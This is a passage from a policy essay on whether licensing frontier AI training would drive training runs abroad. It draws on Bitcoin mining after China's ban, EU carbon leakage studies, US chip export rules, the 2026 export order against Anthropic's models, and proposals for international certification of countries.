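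The following year, OpenAI (2024) gave a similar warning about SB 1047, California State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of large models. The bill would have required safety measures before training began, but not a regulator's permission. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August opposing the bill, OpenAI predicted that it would "lead California’s world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). Fortune (2024) summarised this as a claim that companies would leave.

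Wiener replied that SB 1047 applied to every company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of his statement, concludes that this made the argument about departing companies largely moot. His reply holds for a company that wants to keep selling to Californians, because moving its office to Texas would not exempt it from the bill. It answers OpenAI's statement less completely, because engineers and founders can leave if they expect the industry to grow more slowly, even if the law would still apply to them.

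Governor Newsom's veto prevented a test of who was right. The only test so far is SB 53, a milder law that took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers with headquarters in San Francisco, stayed. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and published a compliance framework before the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied.

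Elon Musk's companies are weak evidence that AI rules make developers move. In July 2024 Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, and he blamed a state law on gender identity in schools. A month later he publicly supported SB 1047. When his AI company, xAI, objected to a different California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, it sued the state.

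SB 53 is a weak test of whether rules cause training to move. Its duties are mostly to publish and report, which costs a large developer very little compared with delaying a run. The largest American training sites, including the ones in Tennessee, Texas and Indiana described earlier, were already outside California because developers had put them where they could get land and electricity. The law also covers developers wherever their chips are, so moving training would not have let them avoid it.

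OpenAI and others may have stayed partly because legislators gave them some of what they wanted. Altman's complaint in 2023 was about a draft of the AI Act, and in the remarks that DW quotes, he added that he had heard the draft was "going to get pulled back". The final Act treated general-purpose models more lightly than some of the proposals then under discussion, and California replaced SB 1047 with something milder. If companies stayed partly for this reason, their decisions are weak evidence of what they would have done under the stricter rules, and their threats to leave had an effect although nobody carried them out.

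### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have followed through more often when they threatened to withhold a product.

| Product | First launch | In the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image models | September 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta called the regulatory environment unpredictable |
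| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition rules in the Digital Markets Act |

Three of these products arrived after delays of roughly four to 18 months. The companies had other reasons to stagger launches, such as translation, so the law may not have caused all of each delay. The AI Act was not the main obstacle in any of the three cases, and its duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

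In every case the model existed and people elsewhere could use it. Google, Meta and Apple could delay their European releases without moving any training runs, because they mostly trained in the United States. These delays are useful evidence about release licences, which would probably make some products late or unavailable in the country that required them, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a training licence would push runs abroad. People who cite a delayed product as proof that AI development is leaving Europe confuse where companies sell with where they train.

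### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining relocated faster than any other large computing industry on record. Miners use specialised computers to compete at solving arithmetic puzzles, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. On 21 May 2021, China's State Council called for a crackdown on mining, and several provinces closed their mines in June.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance publishes the standard estimates of where mining happens. Most miners work through pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. Several large pools gave the centre the locations of the internet addresses their members connected from, and the centre assumed the rest of the network was distributed the same way.

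| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The network's total computing power fell by about half between mid-May and early July, as Chinese miners switched off their machines. By December, the industry had replaced the lost capacity with machines shipped from China and new ones installed elsewhere.

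The zero for August is almost certainly wrong. China's recorded share jumped to 22% in September, and miners could hardly have built a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many had kept mining secretly and connected through foreign proxy servers, which made their machines appear to be in other countries. Germany and Ireland had high recorded shares at the time, though the researchers knew of little large-scale mining in either. The hidden miners apparently became less careful about hiding their location over time.

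The centre's monthly data end in January 2022, but covert mining in China seems to have persisted. Reuters, citing the tracking company Hashrate Index, reported in November 2025 that China had about 14% of the world's mining. So even an outright ban moved perhaps half to two thirds of China's share, and much of the rest continued in secret.

Among the destinations, the United States gained most. It had plenty of electricity and investors, and property rights that miners could rely on. Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and light regulation, and its share more than doubled within months. But its grid could not meet the demand, so the operator cut off miners during the winter, and some had to move again. A developer that chose a country only for its lack of AI rules could run into similar problems.

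### Carbon leakage from European industry

The EU emissions trading system began in 2005. Power stations and large factories must hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the total number of allowances. Economists expected some production to move to countries without a carbon price. They measure this by the leakage rate:

L = increase in emissions abroad ÷ decrease in emissions at home.

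If European factories cut their emissions by 100 tonnes and foreign factories emit 14 tonnes more as a result, the leakage rate is 14%.

In *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, Branger and Quirion (2014) collected predictions from 25 studies that used economic models to simulate climate policies that only some countries adopt. Without a charge on imports, the predicted leakage rates mostly ranged from 5 to 25% and averaged 14%. Models of single industries, such as cement, sometimes gave much higher figures.

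Later studies looked for leakage in real data and mostly did not find it. *Carbon Leakage and Competitiveness of Cement and Steel Industries Under the EU ETS* (Branger, Quirion and Chevallier, 2016) tested whether Europe's net imports of cement and steel rose with the carbon price, and found no significant effect in the system's first two phases, from 2005 to 2012. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) compared trade flows across many industries before and after the system began, and also found no evidence of leakage.

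Trade statistics can miss a multinational that moves production between its own plants. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2022) checked for this using emissions that 1,122 companies had reported by region between 2007 and 2014. The 261 companies subject to the EU's emissions trading system had not shifted emissions from Europe to their operations elsewhere.

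The models predicted moderate leakage, and the data showed none that researchers could detect. The models may still be right, because the EU never imposed the policy that most of them simulated. It gave factories most of their allowances free during these years, partly to prevent leakage, and a company that closed a plant generally lost its free allowances. Carbon was also cheap for much of the period. The price fell almost to zero in 2007 and was around €5 a tonne in 2013. A stronger test is only beginning. In 2026 the EU started to phase out free allowances for some industries and to charge importers of steel, cement and a few other products for the emissions from making them.

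*Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?* (Koch and Basse Mama, 2019) examined the foreign investments of German multinationals and found no general move abroad. But a small group of regulated companies did appear to invest more outside the EU, an exception that may matter for AI. These companies were not in the heaviest industries, and their production was easier to relocate.

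### Which industry does AI training resemble?

| | Bitcoin mining | European heavy industry | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Fits in crates and works wherever there is power | Furnaces and kilns stay where companies built them | Data centres stay put, but a developer can rent one elsewhere |
| Skilled staff | A few technicians at each site | A trained local workforce | Scarce researchers, who can direct a run remotely |
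| Local market | None; a bitcoin is worth the same everywhere | Important for cement, which is costly to transport, and less so for steel | Unnecessary for training, but important for income |
| Number of firms | Thousands of miners | Thousands of companies, with more than 10,000 plants | Perhaps five at the American frontier |

A single training run is about as mobile as Bitcoin mining, and perhaps more so. Chinese miners had to ship their machines or buy new ones, while ByteDance could use chips that somebody else had already installed in Malaysia. If a licence depended only on where training took place, the Bitcoin figures would be the more relevant warning. The whole mining industry rebuilt itself elsewhere in half a year, and AI developers have much more money than the miners had. But they would need much larger sites and face fierce competition for chips.

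Miners could leave China without losing customers, because they had none there. An American developer has both customers and researchers in the United States, so a licence that applied to the company and its sales would make its position more like a cement maker's. The carbon studies suggest that companies with such ties will accept a modest cost rather than move. They can't show how those companies would respond to being refused a licence, because a factory could always buy another allowance and keep operating.

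The covert return of cryptocurrency mining to China is a poor guide to whether large AI training runs could be hidden. Mining machines work almost independently, so an operator can scatter them among warehouses and small power stations. A large training run would need a lot of power at each site even if it were divided among several. Officials would also have only a handful of companies to watch, instead of thousands.

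Averages are also less useful when an industry has so few companies. Losing one steelmaker in a hundred to a carbon price would barely change the average for the whole industry, but if one of five frontier AI developers moved abroad, it could take a fifth of the industry and perhaps the most capable model with it. Koch and Basse Mama's result suggests looking for the company that can move most easily, which in AI would be one that already has a large foreign cluster under contract.

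AI companies also replace their equipment much faster than heavy industry does. A cement kiln can run for decades, so a carbon price might influence where companies build the next one long after the period these studies cover. A typical company depreciates its chips over about five years. If a licence discouraged developers from building at home, the effect on new data centres would probably be visible within one generation of chips.

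## Can a government stop or follow training that goes abroad?

The United States has more power than any other government over training abroad, because American companies design most of the chips and own most of the large data centres. It can keep chips from reaching a foreign site, make cloud companies report on their customers, or forbid a developer to share a model with foreigners. By December 2026 it had aimed its chip controls mostly at China. An American developer that rented a Norwegian cluster for one run would probably still not need anyone's permission.

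### How American rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and they can go from there to Malaysia without entering the United States. American export controls still apply to them because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, claims authority over foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology. A direct product is "the immediate product (including processes and services)" of the technology, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product made abroad without American parts can still be controlled if the factory uses an American design, or American design software or equipment.

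This is a looser connection than territory, nationality or supply, and foreign governments may object to it. The rule works because chipmakers such as TSMC depend on American software and machines and would risk losing them if they ignored it.

Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to send them anywhere in the world for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had confirmed the worldwide requirement in guidance on 31 May, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). These rules did not stop an American company from building in Norway or Japan.

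### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which covered model weights as well as chips. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country, and developers would have needed one to send the weights of an unpublished model abroad if its training had used more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

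Exceptions then divided the world into three groups, a system that Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. The United States and its closest partners had almost unlimited access to chips, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under arms embargoes had none. The third group contained dozens of countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each with a national cap. A company from one of these countries could apply for a special status that allowed it more than six times its country's cap.

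The rule also required American companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, according to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. Such a limit would slow a company planning to shift its data centres abroad over several years, but it would hardly affect a single run. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s at home could have held another million abroad, far more than a run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

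SIA (2025), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, complained to BIS that the rule covered a vast range of ordinary computing products, whatever their use and however small the cluster. The objection was reasonable if the aim was to control a few dozen very large training runs, though SIA's members also wanted to sell more chips.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation" (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The rescission also removed the control on model weights and a related rule that extended that control to some weights produced abroad (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

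### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The rule that replaced it targets the leases that let Chinese companies train in Malaysia and Japan. BIS now maintains that some of these leases were already illegal under an October 2023 ban on exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks that claim. According to Holland & Knight, the test is whether a Chinese tenant uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity.

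Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China or the other restricted countries. BIS calculates total processing performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

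At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP and nearly 11 years to perform 10^26, so the threshold is far below what a frontier developer needs for training. A tenant can't easily stay under it by dividing its contracts, because BIS adds together data centres that share their work. Even the smallest of the three deals described earlier, INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia, is almost seven times the threshold.

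The duties apply to whoever has the hardware, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. American operators are not exempt, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator that already serves such customers on a large scale has 90 days to obtain a licence. If a data centre can't or won't show who owns its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. The rule also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains a model for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight point out.

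BIS also claims authority over chips that are already abroad, because it treats a change of use as a new transfer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that an operator may need permission for chips it has already installed if it starts using them for restricted customers. This power would help a licensing authority, because a ban on new exports does not affect foreign clusters that are already running.

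A separate part of the rule requires licences, with exceptions, for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The table shows how both parts apply to six arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does anyone need a licence for the chips? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 15,000 chips in Japan | Yes, the supplier or the data-centre operator |
| An American company builds its own site in Malaysia | No, if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports |
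| An American company rents from a Singaporean operator in Malaysia | Yes, for new chips that the operator imports |
| A company moves its headquarters and parent from California to Singapore, then builds in Malaysia | Yes |
| An American company uses an Emirati company's site in Abu Dhabi | Yes, unless everyone involved has prior approval |
| An American or French company builds in Norway | No |

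An American company keeps its exemption in Malaysia only while it stays American, which gives it a reason not to move its headquarters. But the rule doesn't discourage it from training in Malaysia, and it can build in Norway whatever its nationality.

Congress could adapt this system to enforce a training licence. It could require suppliers to get permission before providing chips to any data centre that sells more than a certain amount of computing to an unlicensed developer. Foreign operators would then have to ask to see a developer's licence before accepting a very large job, or risk losing their supply of chips. The present threshold would be much too low for this purpose, since hundreds of ordinary companies rent 750 chips.

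It is doubtful that BIS could do this without a new statute. It used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it the power it now claims to have. WilmerHale concludes that BIS's authority for all parts of the November rule is unclear, and sees signs of disagreement inside the government. In its announcement, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

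### What a cloud company can see

A government may find it easier to follow a training run abroad than to stop it. The 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. Commerce proposed rules in January 2024, but Trump revoked the order a year later, before the rules were final. Even if finalised, they would have missed an American developer using an American provider's data centre abroad, because they covered only foreign customers.

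Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued for extending the idea to domestic customers at the frontier. They compare cloud providers to banks, which must check who their customers are and keep records to prevent money laundering. A provider would have four duties:

- protect its data centres and the models in them from theft;
- keep records of how much computing each customer uses;
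- verify customers' identities and some facts about their work, for instance whether a developer has a licence it needs;
- refuse or cut off customers that break the rules.

Providers already have most of the information, since they bill customers for computing time. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also tell from basic technical data whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. But without access to the customer's code and data, a provider couldn't tell what data the customer was training on or whether the customer had run a required safety test.

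A customer could split the work among five providers, each of which would supply 14 million H100-hours, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If providers had to report only jobs above 10^26 FLOP, none of them would report it. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover all five parts, but the authority would have to combine the reports and distinguish the divided run from many unrelated jobs. Heim and colleagues would also apply the duties to companies that train in their own data centres, which could otherwise avoid them by saying they are not customers.

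Such a law would cover a good deal of computing abroad, because American companies own many of the large sites there. It would miss DayOne in Malaysia and G42 in Abu Dhabi unless Congress attached the same duties to the chips they buy. Customers who wanted privacy might also choose foreign providers. Heim and colleagues warn that without similar rules in other countries, AI work could move to places with less oversight.

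The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over some of this by extending export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026 (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but it had not become law when BIS issued the November rule. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January. Its main targets are foreign adversaries, so even if it became law, an American developer could probably keep training in Norway as before.

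### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government applied export controls directly to AI models for the first time. The controls covered Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company had just released to the public, and Mythos 5, which was built on the same technology but had fewer safeguards and was meant for specialised users. The administration had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, which it believed could help people carry out cyberattacks. According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, whose account Rozenshtein summarises, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

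At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Mondaq (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

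Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government on 23 June. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to the letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

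In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

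### How far such an order reaches

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic was an American company and ran the models on servers it controlled. The training location made no difference. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints. That is true for a model file that someone has already copied abroad, but when people use a model over the internet, the company that runs it can be the chokepoint.

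The order had no effect on training. Anthropic could lawfully have trained a successor the same weekend, as long as its foreign staff didn't use the two restricted models for the work. If Anthropic had trained those models in Norway and kept them there, the government could still have pressured its executives in San Francisco, but it would have had to show that American export law covered a model made and stored abroad. A provision of the Diffusion Rule might have helped the government do so.

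Commerce used an "is informed" letter, with which it privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect without public notice or comment. According to Just Security, Commerce has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They are quick, but Commerce has to connect each one to a danger that the export statute or regulations recognise. In its letter to Anthropic, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, although the letter also covered Canadians and Britons.

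Lawyers disagreed about whether Anthropic's users had received an export. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible and distinguished three things the Commerce Department might control. The model's weights are the easiest case, because anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. One of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if it helped somebody build a cyberweapon. Remote use of the model is the hardest to fit into the law, because exporters have traditionally not needed a licence to let foreigners use software over the internet.

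The Harvard Law Review essay is more doubtful. Under the deemed-export rule, Commerce can treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but a person who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival may distil the model by collecting enough answers. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version that runs on a computer, and the rule doesn't cover that version. Anthropic cooperated and did not take the question to court.

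Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the outcome a licensing regime without rules. Developers had no published standard to meet, and couldn't know whether the government would act against a similar model from a competitor. According to Mondaq, foreign businesses now have to consider whether American models might suddenly become unavailable, which could send customers to developers elsewhere. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights would also bar many foreign researchers from the models they work on. That would give researchers in California a good reason to move somewhere like London.

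### The argument that frontier companies can't leave

Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation, argues that the US government could easily stop a frontier company from moving abroad to escape American control completely, and very probably would. Such a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, and could not keep relying on American cloud providers.

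Chips are the most obvious obstacle to moving training abroad. Shipping them out of the United States is an export even if the company doesn't sell them, and the president can require a licence without asking Congress. Smuggling them would be hard because a frontier company would need to move millions, and smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. The company could leave its chips behind and buy new ones abroad, but the government could threaten to cut manufacturers off from American equipment and software if they supplied it.

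The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would let the president go further. Once he has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Even a company that moved abroad without its chips would need foreign banks, landlords and suppliers, and he could block its transactions with them. He could also try to block the transfer of its weights and code.

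A company that went abroad anyway would lose its American investors and bank accounts. Nearly every large international bank does business in the United States and would refuse to deal with the company, which might then have trouble paying salaries. AI companies also seem to be growing more dependent on American investors. The AZB reported in the summer of 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public in the United States.

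A developer that moved to an allied country would not necessarily escape US rules. Redwood Research points out that the US government has used secondary sanctions to make European companies comply with its sanctions on Iran, and has threatened allies to make them restrict chip exports to China. It expects a frontier company's departure to alarm the public and both parties, and concludes that developers can no longer prevent regulation by threatening to leave.

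This argument is convincing about the sudden departure of a whole company, and the speed of the June order supports it. If Redwood Research is right, American companies would find it very hard to escape a licence that binds them wherever they train. The argument is much less reassuring about a licence tied to the place of training, because a company can rent a foreign data centre for three months without leaving the country.

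### Leaving slowly

A company could also build abroad for years before moving its headquarters. Redwood Research expects this to provoke a backlash too, and cites the Diffusion Rule's limit on foreign computing as evidence of political will. But that rule was never enforced and no longer exists. The current rule makes it easier for American companies than for others to build in Malaysia, and the Commerce Department relaxed its controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026.

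Each new foreign site weakens the argument a little. Once the Abu Dhabi site opens, OpenAI could train frontier models there without moving any chips out of the United States. To enforce an order to stop, the American government would then need the cooperation of the Emirati government and of G42, which would probably own the chips.

The United States would still have some influence over such a site. BIS could claim that a new use of the installed chips needed its permission. The United States could also refuse to supply replacement chips, and a developer that fell a generation behind would soon struggle to compete. But a ban on replacements takes a year or two to hurt a developer, so a training run of a few months could finish first.

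### Would the courts allow it?

Emergency powers apply less clearly to this case than Redwood Research suggests. The emergency statute requires a threat from abroad, but a company that leaves because it dislikes a licence is in a dispute with its own government. Officials would have to argue that the threat was foreign control of frontier AI. Redwood Research thinks this argument would succeed because courts have interpreted the requirement broadly. It also argues that the recent ruling against Trump's tariffs would not apply, because the tariffs were taxes and a ban on leaving would be an outright restriction.

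The Berman Amendment also prevents the president from using the statute to control "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review essay, a model and its answers arguably qualify, and Legion made that argument in its lawsuit. The amendment does not apply to export controls, but those have a similar exemption for published software. A company that posted its weights online for anyone to download would therefore have a fairly good defence, and it would also have put the model beyond anyone's control.

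A lawsuit may not help much even if the company has a good case. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the court review that government agencies usually face. The company would probably have to stay in the country while it argued its remaining claims, with its foreign payments blocked. In June, the controls ended a week after Legion sued.

The government would find it harder to keep people in the country than property. Redwood Research accepts that employees could leave with their own money, but doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete. That may be too confident, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and were competing with OpenAI within a few years. But they had American investors and data centres, and a group in exile might have neither.

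### A government that does not want to act

All these powers work only if the president chooses to use them. Recent presidents have tightened and loosened export controls to suit their other aims. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to obtain licences for some chip sales to China. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

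Redwood Research replies that selling chips abroad is different from losing a frontier company. When Nvidia sells a chip to a foreign buyer, its profits and jobs stay in the United States, and the government can stop later sales if it changes its mind. The government can't easily make a company come back. This is a good reason to expect a president to object if OpenAI announced a move to Dubai, but a weaker reason to expect action when an American company rents a cluster there for 50 days.

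If Congress passed a licensing law over a president's objections, he might decline to use export controls against developers who trained abroad. The law would be more reliable if it required the Commerce Department to block chip exports for unlicensed foreign runs. A state such as California can't control exports itself, and the federal government has no obvious reason to help it keep its companies.

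### Developers who were never in the United States

Redwood Research's argument concerns companies that are now American. Foreign developers have no American headquarters to leave, and many have no American investors, so Washington can reach them mainly through the chips they use. This gives it strong leverage over Chinese companies while Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand, but that leverage shrinks as those chipmakers produce more. France's Mistral can build in France without an American licence. The United States could restrict Mistral's training, but currently has no rule that does so.

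The US government could make chip exports depend on how other countries regulate training. Commerce took a step toward this in the November rule, saying it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or trade blacklists. Congress could go further and allow large chip shipments only to countries that license training themselves. This would pressure countries where a developer might train to adopt licensing, but it would punish every chip buyer in a country for its government's decision. It would also give governments that resented it another reason to look for chips elsewhere.

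A condition on the data-centre operator would be narrower. To buy American chips, the operator would have to promise to refuse training runs above a certain size from developers without a licence from a recognised authority. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already expects operators to investigate their customers, so this would add one document to their checks. But the promise would be hard to verify. American officials can't enter a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's consent, and an operator that earns most of its revenue from one customer may not check that customer carefully.

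Britain and France could not copy most of this. Neither has a company like Nvidia, and their companies own little of the world's cloud computing, so they would have to rely on their power over their own companies and markets. The government of the country where the chips are is best placed to monitor what happens there. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres in the country would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures would show which sites were large enough for a frontier run, but not who was training what. Another government could use them to follow its own developers only if Malaysia shared them.

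## Could agreements between countries close the gap?

If Malaysia and the United States both licensed large training runs to the same standard, an American developer would gain little by renting chips in Johor. Researchers have designed several agreements that could bring this about, some by having an international body supervise governments and others by tracking the chips. Governments have adopted none of them. The talks that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 concern incidents and testing more than permission to train.

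### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. They call the method jurisdictional certification, and it would work as follows:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a country regulates civilian AI.
2. Each member writes the standards into its own law and enforces them against its own developers and data centres.
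3. The organisation audits the member's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones.
5. They can also stop exporting chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

The standards could include a training licence. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring one for any model above 10^24 FLOP, and developers would have to give their regulator the details before training. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and would have to turn away unlicensed developers. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so a data centre just above the chip threshold could train a model that needs a licence in about a month. The duty to turn away unlicensed developers would do most to limit relocation, because a data centre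 operator in Malaysia, for example, would have to ask an American developer for its licence.

National regulators would carry out the inspections, mainly to protect secrets. Safety checks may require access to a developer's methods, and the United States would not want an international staff to pass them to its rivals. But the organisation would then have to rely on each government's honesty. A government that wants its own developer to win has a reason to overlook an unlicensed run, and the auditors might never find out. Countries too small to build a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

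The import ban could in theory cover more than a release licence. Suppose a company trains a model in an uncertified country, never sells access to it, and uses it to design medicines. A release licence would not apply to the model, but the import ban would cover the medicines. Enforcing the ban would be very difficult, because inspectors could not tell from a pill which model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban would probably work best against AI services with a known supplier.

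Trade sanctions usually have a free-rider problem, because they cost the country that imposes them and each country hopes that others will act. Trager and colleagues would make the restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with outsiders could lose its own certificate. This would strengthen the agreement while it lasted, but the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

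The restrictions would also have to comply with World Trade Organization rules, which allow exceptions for protecting life, health and essential security. Trager and colleagues think that controls would probably qualify if they followed an agreed international standard and reduced the risk. A ban that customs officers couldn't enforce might not meet the second condition.

### Aviation, banking and shipping

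The plan borrows most from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground airlines, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have similar policies.

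Members also help each other comply. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. This modest success is better evidence than the accident totals that Trager and colleagues cite. The totals fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, but better aircraft and navigation must account for much of the improvement.

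The Financial Action Task Force does similar work against money laundering. It assesses each country and puts those with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% to 76%. Trager and colleagues accept that it is much harder to measure whether criminals launder less money. The task force therefore also assesses whether a country's controls work in practice. An AI organisation would have to do the same, since a country could pass a fully compliant licensing law and then approve every application.

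A common standard can fail when countries have little reason to enforce it, as has happened in shipping. A ship is mainly subject to the law of the country that registers it, and owners can choose that country. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, although few of the owners live there. International safety standards formally applied to these fleets, but some registries earned fees from owners and had little reason to enforce the standards. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, was wrecked off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil.

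In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports, where they could detain unsafe ones. The International Maritime Organization now also audits its member countries, and Trager and colleagues say failing an audit has serious consequences because other countries may delay or refuse the failing country's ships. Port inspections work because a ship has to enter a port to earn money. When a company trains a model for internal use, other countries have no similar chance to inspect it, so countries with lenient rules would be harder to correct in AI than they were in shipping.

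### Recognising each other's licences

Two countries could also accept each other's training licences. The run described earlier, split equally between Norway and Canada, would then need one licence instead of two. Developers would also spend less time waiting for approval, which would give them less reason to move a run abroad.

Developers might apply to whichever authority was most lenient. A developer that expected a refusal at home could get its licence from the other country and still train at home. Aviation avoids this with a shared minimum standard. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's, according to Trager and colleagues, and the EU has a similar rule. Countries could also require each developer to apply where it has its headquarters.

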